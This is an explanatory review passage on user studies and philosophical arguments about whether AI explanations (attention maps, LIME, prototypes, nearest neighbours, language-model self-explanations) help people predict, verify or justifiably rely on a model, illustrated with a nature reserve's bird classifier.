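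In a second study by some of the same researchers, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), people watched a model answer 100 questions and repeatedly ranked how well it handled four types of question: actions, attributes, objects and counting. Everyone saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities, and half also saw attention maps. By the end, the correlation between people's rankings and the true ranking for one model was 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them. For an older model, it was 0.76 without maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

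The first result is the best for attention maps in any of these studies, and it is closer to a test of understanding the whole model than a prediction about one picture is. But each group had only ten people, so two or three who ranked badly could have lowered the 0.61 considerably. Ranking four types of question is also a coarse test, because someone can learn that a model is bad at counting without knowing why.

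Neither study included a group that saw meaningless maps. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) used this control in a trial of saliency maps, in which people guessed the ages of faces with a model's help. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding a map didn't significantly change their accuracy or trust, whether the map came from a good model, came from a bad one, or was random. Because Alipour and colleagues didn't test random maps, they can't tell how much people learned from the attention weights and how much they gained from having to study a picture for longer.

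### Does low trust show that attention explains nothing?

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) started from Jain and Wallace's finding that attention often disagrees with gradients. They asked whether attention helps people when it does agree with measures of importance. They chose image classification because earlier studies had reported such agreement there, and recruited 180 students with no background in computer vision. All nine groups of students saw a network's labels for photographs of birds, and eight also saw explanations, each from a different method.

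The paper calls five methods attention: CAM, GradCAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad. All five produce saliency maps. VGG-16, the convolutional network in the main experiment, has no attention weights, so the experiment can't show whether attention weights help people, even in tasks where the weights agree with other measures.

The paper measures whether people's trust in the network is justified. "Justified positive trust" is the percentage of the network's correct labels that a person expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" is the percentage of its mistakes that they expected to be wrong. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Trusting every label and distrusting every label both give a sum of 100, and a higher sum means that the person can tell the network's correct labels from its mistakes.

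On these measures, Akula and Zhu found no significant difference between the groups shown saliency maps and the group shown no explanation. Students rated the maps' usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9. They rated TCAV, which reports how much a named concept such as stripes matters to a class, at 7.4, and a method that shows what change to the picture would have produced another label at 7.2. Both methods also led to significantly higher trust and reliance than the maps.

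The title claims much more than the results show. With about 20 people per group, the study may have missed a small effect, and the paper doesn't give the trust scores that would show how close the groups were. More importantly, an explanation can be true even if it doesn't help untrained people spot mistakes. The results are evidence that students without training got little from saliency maps, but they don't settle what counts as an explanation.

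### Doctors and highlighted words

Experts might get more from an attention map because they know which parts of an input ought to matter. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each classify 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomized trial. A transformer called XLNet suggested a type and gave its probability. In some conditions, the interface also marked the words of the abstract according to their attention weights, averaged over the heads of the last layer.

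After each article, the doctors rated from 1 to 5 how much the probability and the marked words had helped them. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. The words did much worse, and their rating depended on how the interface drew the weights:

| Average helpfulness of the marked words (1 to 5) | Best-rated display reported | Bars under the words |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | 2.58 (colored background) | 1.75 |
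| Broad syntheses | 2.32 (colored background) | 1.57 |
| Randomized trials | 2.34 (darker or lighter text) | 1.62 |
| Non-randomized trials | 2.09 (colored background) | 1.63 |

The doctors reported an average frustration of 49 with bars, 30 with colored backgrounds and 28 with plain text. The researchers had expected bars to do well because people judge lengths more precisely than shades of color, but a bar under every word of an abstract is tiring to read. The averages come from five doctors whose answers varied widely, so the order could easily change with another five.

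All three displays showed the same kind of weights, so a low rating may reflect how the weights were drawn as much as the weights themselves. Averaging can also hide what individual attention heads do, so a low rating for the averaged weights is weak evidence about what a doctor could learn from a well-chosen head.

The high rating for the probability is easier to explain, because XLNet classified test articles with an average F1 score of 0.97. A doctor could usually accept a confident suggestion, which helps someone with 200 articles to sort even if they don't understand why the model chose "systematic review". The ratings measure only how much help the doctors felt they got. Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether the marked words helped the doctors classify articles correctly or notice the model's mistakes.

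### The picture with the leaves removed

Direct tests with lay users suggest that attention maps help them a little or not at all. The two studies that found a benefit were small, and neither separated the effect of the information in the maps from the effect of looking longer. The evidence on experts consists of five doctors' opinions of one way of averaging the attention weights. None of these studies tested what experts could predict with an attention map, so they don't show that experts can't use one.

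None of the studies showed people a model's attention weights and then asked what the model would do if the picture changed. The group that redrew the maps came closest, but they changed the attention, not the picture. Researchers have used such a test for other displays. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), people saw explanations built from saliency maps and judged which of two partly covered versions of a picture the model would score higher.

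The reserve could run the same kind of test with attention. Its engineer would replace the leaves with snow in several hundred photographs, then pick equal numbers whose labels changed and whose labels stayed the same. One group of visitors would see each original photograph with its own attention map, another would see it with a map from a different photograph, and a third would see it without a map. Everyone would predict whether the snow changes the label. If visitors with the real maps did no better than those with the mismatched ones, the engineer could check whether a simple program can predict the changes from the real maps. If it can, the visitors are missing information in the maps. Otherwise, training visitors to read the maps is unlikely to help.

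## Which explanations help most when they are tested side by side?

The reserve's managers can't choose between similar photographs and a map by comparing how much each helped in its own study, because the studies used different models and tasks. Ranking explanations requires testing several kinds in the same study, and even then the ranking can depend on the task, as it did for ProtoPNet and GradCAM in HIVE.

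### Five explanations of reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a person's record whether they earned more than \$50,000 a year. LIME listed up to five words or facts with their weights, and Anchors gave a rule. The "decision boundary" method changed the input step by step until the output flipped, and showed the model's margin at each step. The fourth kind used prototypes, and the fifth combined the other four.

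The prototypes came from a network that scores each class by the input's similarity to the closest prototype of that class:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the network's vector for the input and $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for class $c$, 40 for reviews and 20 for incomes. Unlike ProtoPNet, which adds up many matches, this network uses only the best one. The display could therefore show a single earlier case and the words or facts that mattered most for the match. Students who saw this display were apparently predicting the behavior of a slightly different model than the other groups were.

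The students made predictions before and after they saw explanations. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of error for a 95 per cent interval. Its first two columns divide the answers by type of data, and its last two divide the same answers by type of test:

| | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
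| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME with income records and prototypes with altered inputs. This is weak evidence, because about one comparison in twenty would pass the usual threshold even if no explanation had any effect. LIME's 9.6-point lead over prototypes on income records doesn't show that it works better there, since the margin of error is roughly 13 points. The margin is that wide because only a few students tested each method on each kind of data. All five methods show a gain with altered inputs, but some of that gain may come from practice.

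LIME may have done better with income records because every record contains the same few facts, such as age and education. A student who learns how much one of them counts can use that for the next person, but knowing the weight of "funny" in one review doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

Explanations of reviews could still help when the altered version kept the important words. The model classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words that LIME had marked as positive, and the output stayed the same. With LIME or prototypes, 5 of 6 answers about it were right, up from 3 of 6. For the "bittersweet" review, LIME gave each of the five words a weight below 0.04 and attributed almost the whole score to a constant of 0.91, so a student couldn't tell which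 change would flip the output.

The students' ratings didn't match these gains. They rated LIME highest for both kinds of data, although it raised their accuracy on reviews by only 1 point. For income records, they gave prototypes the lowest rating, 4.2 out of 7, and gave 5.1 to the composite display, which raised their accuracy by 0.3 points. For both kinds of data, higher ratings of individual explanations did not reliably go with better predictions.

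### The explanation people choose

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, measured only which explanations people preferred. They showed 455 online workers pairs of explanations of the same output, drawn from six methods, and asked which was better. The models classified small photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeat recordings.

When nearest neighbours from the training data were one of the two options, people chose them 90 per cent of the time for photographs, 85 per cent for heartbeats and 71 per cent for spoken words. For tweets, they chose neighbours only 44 per cent of the time and LIME 70 per cent. The researchers noticed that the nearest tweets often seemed unrelated to the one being explained, while the words LIME coloured were usually those a reader would expect.

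The heartbeat result shows that a preference may have little to do with understanding. The researchers didn't expect ordinary participants to know how to read the recordings, so they supplied the correct label in the attention-check questions. Someone who can't recognise an abnormal heartbeat can still see that two traces look alike, and may choose the neighbours for that reason alone.

An informative explanation can also score badly in a preference test. Jeyakumar and colleagues mention maps that highlight the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane, and suggest that people like such maps less because they expect the plane to matter. But if the model does rely on the sky, an engineer needs to know that. People also can't tell from a single explanation whether the method would produce the same one again. LIME and Anchors sometimes gave different explanations of the same input when the researchers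 reran them. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that their results show which methods appeal to laypeople, not which are superior.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nearest neighbours also did well in a test of skill, but only for some pictures. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants whether the ResNet-34 network had labelled pictures correctly. Half judged pictures from ImageNet, which has many everyday objects, and the other half judged pictures of different dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence in its label, and most also saw either the three nearest training images from the predicted class or one of three heatmaps.

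Two of the heatmaps, GradCAM and extremal perturbation, depend on the classifier. The third came from a separate network that outlines the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. It was a useful control because if people did as well with it as with the other two, they can't have gained much from what those maps showed about the classifier.

The network was right about a third of the pictures and wrong about a third. The rest were pictures that the researchers had altered slightly to make it fail. The columns for right and wrong labels cover only the unaltered pictures:

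| Correct judgements | ImageNet, all | Label right | Label wrong | Dogs, all | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
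| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest neighbours than with GradCAM or the map of the prominent object. They also did 3.6 points better than with the confidence score alone, though Nguyen and colleagues don't report that difference as significant. Neighbours helped people with both right and wrong labels, so extra trust in the network can't explain the gain. For example, when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked.

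The three heatmaps didn't differ significantly on ImageNet, so people may have used them mainly to find the object, which they could usually do without help. For GradCAM and extremal perturbation, the researchers also checked how well each map overlapped with the object, a common automatic measure of quality. This overlap had almost no relation to how often people judged the label correctly.

On images of dogs, people were significantly less accurate when they saw nearest neighbours than when they saw only the confidence score. They accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect, because the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the real one. Ordinary neighbours can therefore reduce accuracy, an effect Ford and Keane couldn't test for in their study of Kannada digits.

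The ranking for dogs reverses when the pictures come in their natural proportions. ResNet-34 labels about 71 per cent of the dog photographs correctly and with high confidence. People who saw neighbours accepted 97 per cent of those labels, while those who saw only the confidence score accepted 87 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the natural mix, neighbours came first with 82.9 per cent. That was only slightly better than the 81.1 per cent that a program would have scored by accepting every label above a fixed confidence. On ImageNet, the same weighting removed most of the advantage of neighbours over heatmaps, and both then scored about 4 points higher than confidence alone.

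Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the five who saw GradCAM. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance. Neither group clearly beat the online participants who saw the same display, so knowing how a method works doesn't seem to have made it much more useful.

All these participants judged whether a label was right, whereas those in *One Explanation is Not Enough* had to predict a network's scores for partly covered pictures. The paper's "structured attention graph" starts from small parts of a picture that are each enough to keep the network's confidence at 90 per cent or more of its original level, and shows how far the confidence drops as more patches are removed. In a study with 100 people, those who saw the graph answered significantly more questions correctly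 than those who saw either of two saliency maps. The graph includes the network's confidence for several partly covered versions of the picture, so people could have read some answers off it or worked them out from a similar version. Even so, the result is a reason to show such versions to someone who wants to know what would change the output.

### A model's own account of its answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's written explanations of its answers help people predict what it will say next. They told 28 volunteers how a "robot", in fact GPT-4, had answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", and asked them to predict its answer to a related one, such as "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Some explanations were step-by-step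 reasoning, and others were justifications that GPT-4 gave after its answer.

With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 14 answers in 700, and even that might come from having a second try, because no group answered twice without explanations. The largest gain, from 76 to 82 per cent, was for questions that added a relevant fact. When the new question reversed an assumption of the old one, accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

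The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation tended to help when it stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A volunteer took eligibility as the criterion and concluded that few American pupils are guaranteed lunch. But another explanation described something as possible "if all conditions align". The new question changed a condition, and the volunteer couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737.

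Some explanations misled people who had been right. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would answer that police officers were in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

The volunteers saw no examples, prototypes or highlighted words, so the study can show whether GPT-4's explanations are better than nothing, but not whether they are better than LIME. A second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, compares verbal explanations with highlighted text, but a language model makes the predictions instead of people. The predicting model's accuracy rose by 18 to 24 points when it saw the other model's step-by-step reasoning, by 10 to 17 with the most important sentence, by 3 to 4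 with a justification written after the answer, and hardly at all with single words. One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, by about 18 points compared with 24 for its own, so much of the reasoning was about the text and not the model.

There is little reason to expect the same ranking from people. In the study with volunteers, language models that took the same kind of test gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model, while people gained 2. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models acting as users often seem to work out the right answer themselves, so explanations change few of their predictions. When the researchers replaced the class names with codes, the best "explanation" simply revealed which code stood for which class. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), special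 training made models' explanations more helpful to weak predictors, but the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong predictors.

### Which differences hold up

The main comparisons with people, in the order of the studies above, are:

| Explanation | Task | Measure | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predict outputs for income records | Accuracy | +11.3 points | Same people before explanations |
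| LIME | Predict outputs for film reviews | Accuracy | +1.0 | Same people before explanations |
| Prototypes | Predict outputs for altered reviews and records | Accuracy | +9.5 | Same people before explanations |
| Nearest neighbours | Choose the better explanation of a photograph's label | Share of choices | 90% | Other explanations (50% would mean no preference) |
| LIME | Choose the better explanation of a tweet's label | Share of choices | 70% | Other explanations (50% would mean no preference) |
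| Nearest neighbours | Judge labels of everyday objects | Accuracy | +3.6 | Confidence score only |
| GradCAM | Judge labels of everyday objects | Accuracy | +0.1 | Confidence score only |
| Nearest neighbours | Judge labels of dog breeds | Accuracy | −4.5 | Confidence score only |
| GradCAM | Judge labels of dog breeds | Accuracy | −1.2 | Confidence score only |
| Structured attention graph | Say which covered picture scores higher | Accuracy | Significantly higher | Two saliency maps |
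| GPT-4's explanations | Predict its answer to a changed question | Accuracy | +2.0 | Same people before explanations |

Here too, how much people liked an explanation, or how much surer they felt after reading it, had little to do with how much it helped. The contrast was largest for nearest neighbours, which people chose 90 per cent of the time for photographs but which added only a few points to accuracy. Those two figures come from different pictures and models, however.

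No type of explanation helped most in every test. LIME clearly helped only with income records, and prototypes clearly helped only when students could see the explained input next to the altered one. Nearest neighbours helped more than heatmaps with everyday objects, in a set where the network was usually wrong, but not with dogs.

Participants' unfamiliarity with many of the 120 breeds doesn't seem to explain the result for dogs. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. Knowing it went with a gain of at most 6 points on ImageNet, and a difference of about 2 points or less in either direction on dogs. Having heard of a Gordon setter evidently isn't enough to tell one from a similar breed. It may matter more whether people can see the difference between the classes in the pictures they are given.

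That would also explain an apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found examples most useful for unfamiliar classes. Their participants saw two images from each of two possible classes. Nguyen and colleagues showed neighbours only from the class that the network had predicted, so a person who saw three mountain dogs saw nothing to suggest a Gordon setter. Nobody has tested the two arrangements against each other, but the reserve could easily do so. For a bird labelled "robin", it could show half the visitors five robins, and the other half three robins and three birds of the next most likely species.

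## Can users be justified in relying on a model they do not understand?

Visitors may not need any of these displays to have good reason to trust the classifier. The ranger found 480 of its 500 labels right, or 96 per cent. If she picked those photographs at random from the reserve's summer camera photographs, the classifier's accuracy on all such photographs is very likely between 94 and 98 per cent. She can reasonably accept the next summer label without knowing how the classifier produced it. A visitor who hasn't checked any labels can take the ranger's word, just as the ranger took the ornithologist's word about the birds.

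### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trust in opaque models in medicine, arguing that such models cause fewer problems for knowledge than many scholars believe. Their argument rests on computational reliabilism, a theory that *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed for computer simulations. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. In his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Defenders of transparency instead ask for an account of how the algorithm got from the input to the output.

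Durán compares algorithms to microscopes. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, because trained observers use it, and because other scientists can accept or reject what they report. He sorts the signs of a reliable algorithm in a similar way:

- technical performance, such as error rates, tests on new data and the past success of the techniques used;
- scientific practice, such as whether experts chose the data and whether the categories fit established knowledge;
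- social scrutiny, such as debate and attempts to replicate the results.

High accuracy alone doesn't justify relying on a model. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Durán thinks nobody would be justified in believing its classifications, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that don't belong in a calculation about the shape of a mouth. The example makes his theory more plausible but also harder to use, because users can read an accuracy figure but can't judge whether the developers chose sensible categories, so they have to trust people who can.

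Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They point out that being justified in believing a result doesn't always justify acting on it, which Durán and Jongsma accept. A doctor may be justified in believing that a drug would prolong a patient's life, but still be wrong to prescribe it if the patient doesn't want it.

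### The first snow

In December the classifier labels a photograph of a robin on snow. The ranger checked only summer photographs, so the 96 per cent accuracy she found is an average over cases unlike this one and is not evidence for or against the new label.

How serious this is for computational reliabilism depends on what "reliable" means. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the theory as frequentist, which would make an algorithm's reliability depend on how often it has been right. Durán himself prefers to call reliability a propensity, and denies that it is merely a track record. He follows the philosopher William Alston, who considers an instrument reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases. Under this definition, a claim of reliability is incomplete until someone states the range.

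Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to what local clinicians judged best. (Disagreeing with local doctors isn't the same as being wrong, but it is a reason to check.)

This reply is good but limited. The ranger can say that her figure holds for summer photographs from the reserve's own cameras, and she can extend that range by testing the classifier on 50 photographs taken in snow. If it gets only 10 of them right, she should stop relying on it in winter, even if nobody knows why it fails.

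But the user has to notice when a photograph falls outside the range the classifier was tested on. She would notice snow, but she couldn't see that a new camera compresses its files differently, and compression marks misled the ProtoPNets that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. Every new photograph also differs from the tested ones in many harmless ways. If she doesn't know what the classifier responds to, she can't tell these differences from the dangerous ones, so she will either trust too many labels or throw away good ones.

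### When should a user follow the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the model turns out to be right. They call this outcome-graded reliance. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, and a bank lends to both because a model predicts they will repay. One does and the other doesn't. By this definition, the bank was right to follow the model in one case and wrong in the other, although it had the same information in both.

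They propose strategy-graded reliance instead. A person relies appropriately if she follows the model when she can expect it to do better than she would, and otherwise decides for herself. This standard is closer to justification because it depends on what she could know at the time.

If a user knows only her own overall record and the model's, she should follow whichever is better, and together they can then do no better than that one alone. She can improve on that if she also knows where the model tends to fail. Fok and Weld mention photographers who let the camera set the exposure but override it in snowy landscapes, where they know it errs. They can do this without an explanation of each exposure.

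### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld think an explanation helps with a single decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, a model predicts that there is a way through a maze, which would take a person a long time to work out for herself. If the model also draws the path, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

With such a check, even a weak model is useful. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $h$ the person's own accuracy on the cases that the model gets wrong. If she can always tell whether the model is right, and solves the remaining cases herself, their joint accuracy is

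$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

Fok and Weld use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a person and a model together do better than either alone. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent. If the reserve's classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and a visitor 60 per cent, together they would reach 96 per cent.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that people could use the explanation to verify the model's answer, people and models together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves and presumably already knew the results, which could have biased their sorting.

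The argument doesn't require explanations to be faithful. A path through the maze is a good check even if the model found its answer in some other way. A faithful explanation may also be useless as a check. If a model highlights the cheerful sentences in a film review that ends in disappointment, a reader sees a credible reason for a wrong answer. A model may also give the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the answer because of that reason makes a mistake she would have avoided by copying it.

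The three displays allow different checks. The visitor can compare her bird with a similar past case whose label has been confirmed. If the classifier labels her bird a robin but the confirmed robins look nothing like it, she can reject the label. As with the dog breeds that Nguyen and colleagues tested, this works only if she can see the difference between the species. She is checking the bird, and may learn nothing about the classifier.

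A prototype match is a weaker check because it covers only part of the bird. A beak that matches a robin's may match the beaks of several other species equally well. But a visibly bad match gives the user a reason for doubt.

An attention map usually doesn't settle the question. If it is bright over the breast, she knows where to look but still has to identify the bird. A map would help much more if the classifier reported only whether a photograph contains a bird. If the map lit up a well-camouflaged bird among the branches, she could verify the answer by looking there and seeing it. But if the map lit up a twig, she couldn't conclude that there was no bird elsewhere. Fok and Weld make the same point about text, where a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born but not whether a review is positive.

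### Testing what a picture suggests

People also use explanations to form beliefs about more than one answer, for example that the classifier relies on the red breast. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that nobody should accept such a belief just because it seems the most plausible reading of a picture. The belief has to yield a prediction that could turn out wrong, and the prediction should distinguish it from rival beliefs.

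They measure how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$ with a formula from Schupbach and Sprenger, here without the term for background knowledge:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \lnot E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \lnot E)}$$

The result is 1 if $H$ explains the evidence perfectly, 0 if $H$ is irrelevant to it, and −1 if $H$ would have explained the opposite. Suppose a map is bright where a robin's breast overlaps some leaves, and the engineer thinks the classifier is equally likely to be using the breast or the leaves. She replaces the leaves with snow. The label has a 0.95 probability of staying the same if the classifier uses the breast, and 0.05 if it uses the leaves. An unchanged label therefore raises the probability that it uses the breast from 0.5 to 0.95, and a changed label lowers it to 0.05. If the label is unchanged, the breast hypothesis scores 0.9 and the leaf hypothesis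 −0.9. Both hypotheses would score 0 on another summer photograph with the same kind of map.

Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in science, where researchers want to learn about the world from a model's success. They describe a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to recognise images of tumorous tissue. The regions highlighted by its activation maps suggested that it had found the tumour, but it might have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers then stained the same tissue with dyes that make tumours visible, and the stained regions agreed with the maps. This was a real test, because the maps could have failed it, but it doesn't fully rule out the brightness explanation. If tumours are also brighter than the tissue around them, a network that responds only to brightness would pass too.

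Agreement with what experts already believe is weaker evidence. Wagner and colleagues built another network, which predicts whether a tumour has a particular genetic instability. One of its several attention maps highlighted mucous regions, which pathologists already link to that instability. Boge and Mosig point out that researchers needed this knowledge to interpret the map at all, so the agreement can't also count as a test of their interpretation.

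A visitor can't stain tissue or edit hundreds of photographs, so the engineer does the testing and tells her the result, perhaps in a notice that the classifier is unreliable in snow. Her justification still rests on testimony, but she now learns where the model fails, which she couldn't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

### Similar cases against weighted features

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) watched 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, decide when to follow a model. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than \$50,000, and half guessed from an online biography which of five professions a person had.

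Everyone first judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with the model's prediction, thinking aloud. For eight cases they saw LIME's weights, as bars or coloured words. For the other eight they saw the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5 per cent. The figures for right and wrong predictions follow from the counts that the researchers published:

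| Correct decisions | Income, all | Model right | Model wrong | Biographies, all | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 73% | 41% | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| With LIME | 60.6% | 86% | 18% | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 91% | 38% | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

People shown LIME explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. People shown similar cases improved when the model was right and got almost no worse when it was wrong, so overall they did better than they had alone and better than the model.

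Participants drew on three kinds of intuition when they overruled the model. Some had a strong view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored a prediction to the contrary. Others had views about the features and distrusted, for example, an explanation that put too much weight on age. The third kind concerned the model's limits, such as its trouble with unusual cases. LIME's coloured words seemed to interfere with people's own judgement, and one participant complained that they made them "think less". People found it easier to set similar cases aside until they had formed a view. Similar cases could also teach them something new. One participant learned from a similar biography that a book club was a sign of a teacher.

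Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing that the model had been wrong about both of the similar cases. This happened in 23 decisions, and the model was wrong about the new case in all of them. People decided correctly in 20 of the 23. When the model was wrong about the new case but had not been wrong about both similar cases, people decided correctly in only 14 of 55 decisions. The display therefore worked largely by showing how the model had done on cases like the new one. The ranger's overall figure leaves out this information, which people could use without understanding the model.

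Chen, Liao and colleagues rightly call their statistics exploratory. No group saw the predictions without an explanation, and everyone had already judged the same cases once. The researchers also included more of the models' mistakes than people would normally see. On ordinary data, the two models were right 80.8 and 75.4 per cent of the time. If people's rates stayed the same, those shown similar cases would score about 81 and 76 per cent, which only matches the models. They would still beat people shown LIME explanations, who would score about 73 per cent on both tasks.

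### What the user has to bring

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), a theoretical paper by a different Chen, with Feng and colleagues, helps to explain why. They distinguish knowing the right answers to a task, knowing what the model will answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. They prove that an explanation can improve people's predictions of the model's answer. But once people have seen that answer, an explanation can't help them find the right one or spot a mistake unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Without that knowledge, complementary performance is impossible on tasks that people can't already do perfectly.

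The proof makes these assumptions:

- The program computes the explanation from the model alone, without further information about right answers.
- The model's answer is already the best guess that anyone could extract from it for that input.
- The person has no knowledge of the task that she could connect with the explanation.

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the right answer, $g$ for the model and $E$ for the explanation. Since $E$ depends only on $X$ and $g$, it adds nothing about $Y$ for someone who already has both:

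$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

By the second assumption, the best guess from $X$ and $g$ is the model's answer, so a person with no knowledge of her own can't do better than copy it. The researchers imagine an alien who sorts articles by topic but knows no human language. If a program highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

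Real users and real displays often break the theorem's assumptions, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds. The maze path helps because people know that a path isn't allowed to cross a wall. The similar cases in the income study came with their true answers, which the program didn't get from the model, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information, such as how often the model is right when a certain word weighs heavily in its answer. The theorem does apply to an attention map shown alone, so a visitor who knows nothing about birds or photographs can't use the map to catch a wrong label.

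The researchers also ran an experiment with 242 people, which illustrates the role of intuition but doesn't test the theorem. Participants judged incomes from age and education with the help of a simulated model. They agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time when the two features were labelled only "A" and "B", and 54 per cent when they could see what the features were. Among the 70 people who thought that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, 91 per cent of judgements agreed with the model when the explanation highlighted education and 84 per cent when it highlighted age, though the predictions were the same. People mostly deferred to the model unless they had intuitions about the features, in which case they used the explanation to check whether the model matched those intuitions. As in the earlier studies of projection, this check helps only if the intuitions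 are right.

### Appeals, repairs and lemon juice

Some users need to understand a model even when everyone has good reason to rely on it. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95 per cent of applicants and rejects someone who thinks she is among the other 5 per cent. That accuracy rate is the same for every applicant, so she can't use it to argue her case. She needs to know what counted against her, and whether it was true and relevant. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish loan applicants and defendants, who may want to appeal, from patients, who care more about getting the right diagnosis.

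An engineer who has to repair a model is in a similar position. After the ranger's test in the snow, the reserve can stop using the classifier in winter. To fix it, the engineer could add photographs of robins on snow to the training data, and the score might improve. But if those photographs show no other birds on snow, the classifier may learn snow as a second shortcut. She is much more likely to collect the right photographs if she knows that the classifier relied on the leaves. Fok and Weld expect little from explanations in single decisions, but they think explanations may be better suited to this kind of work.

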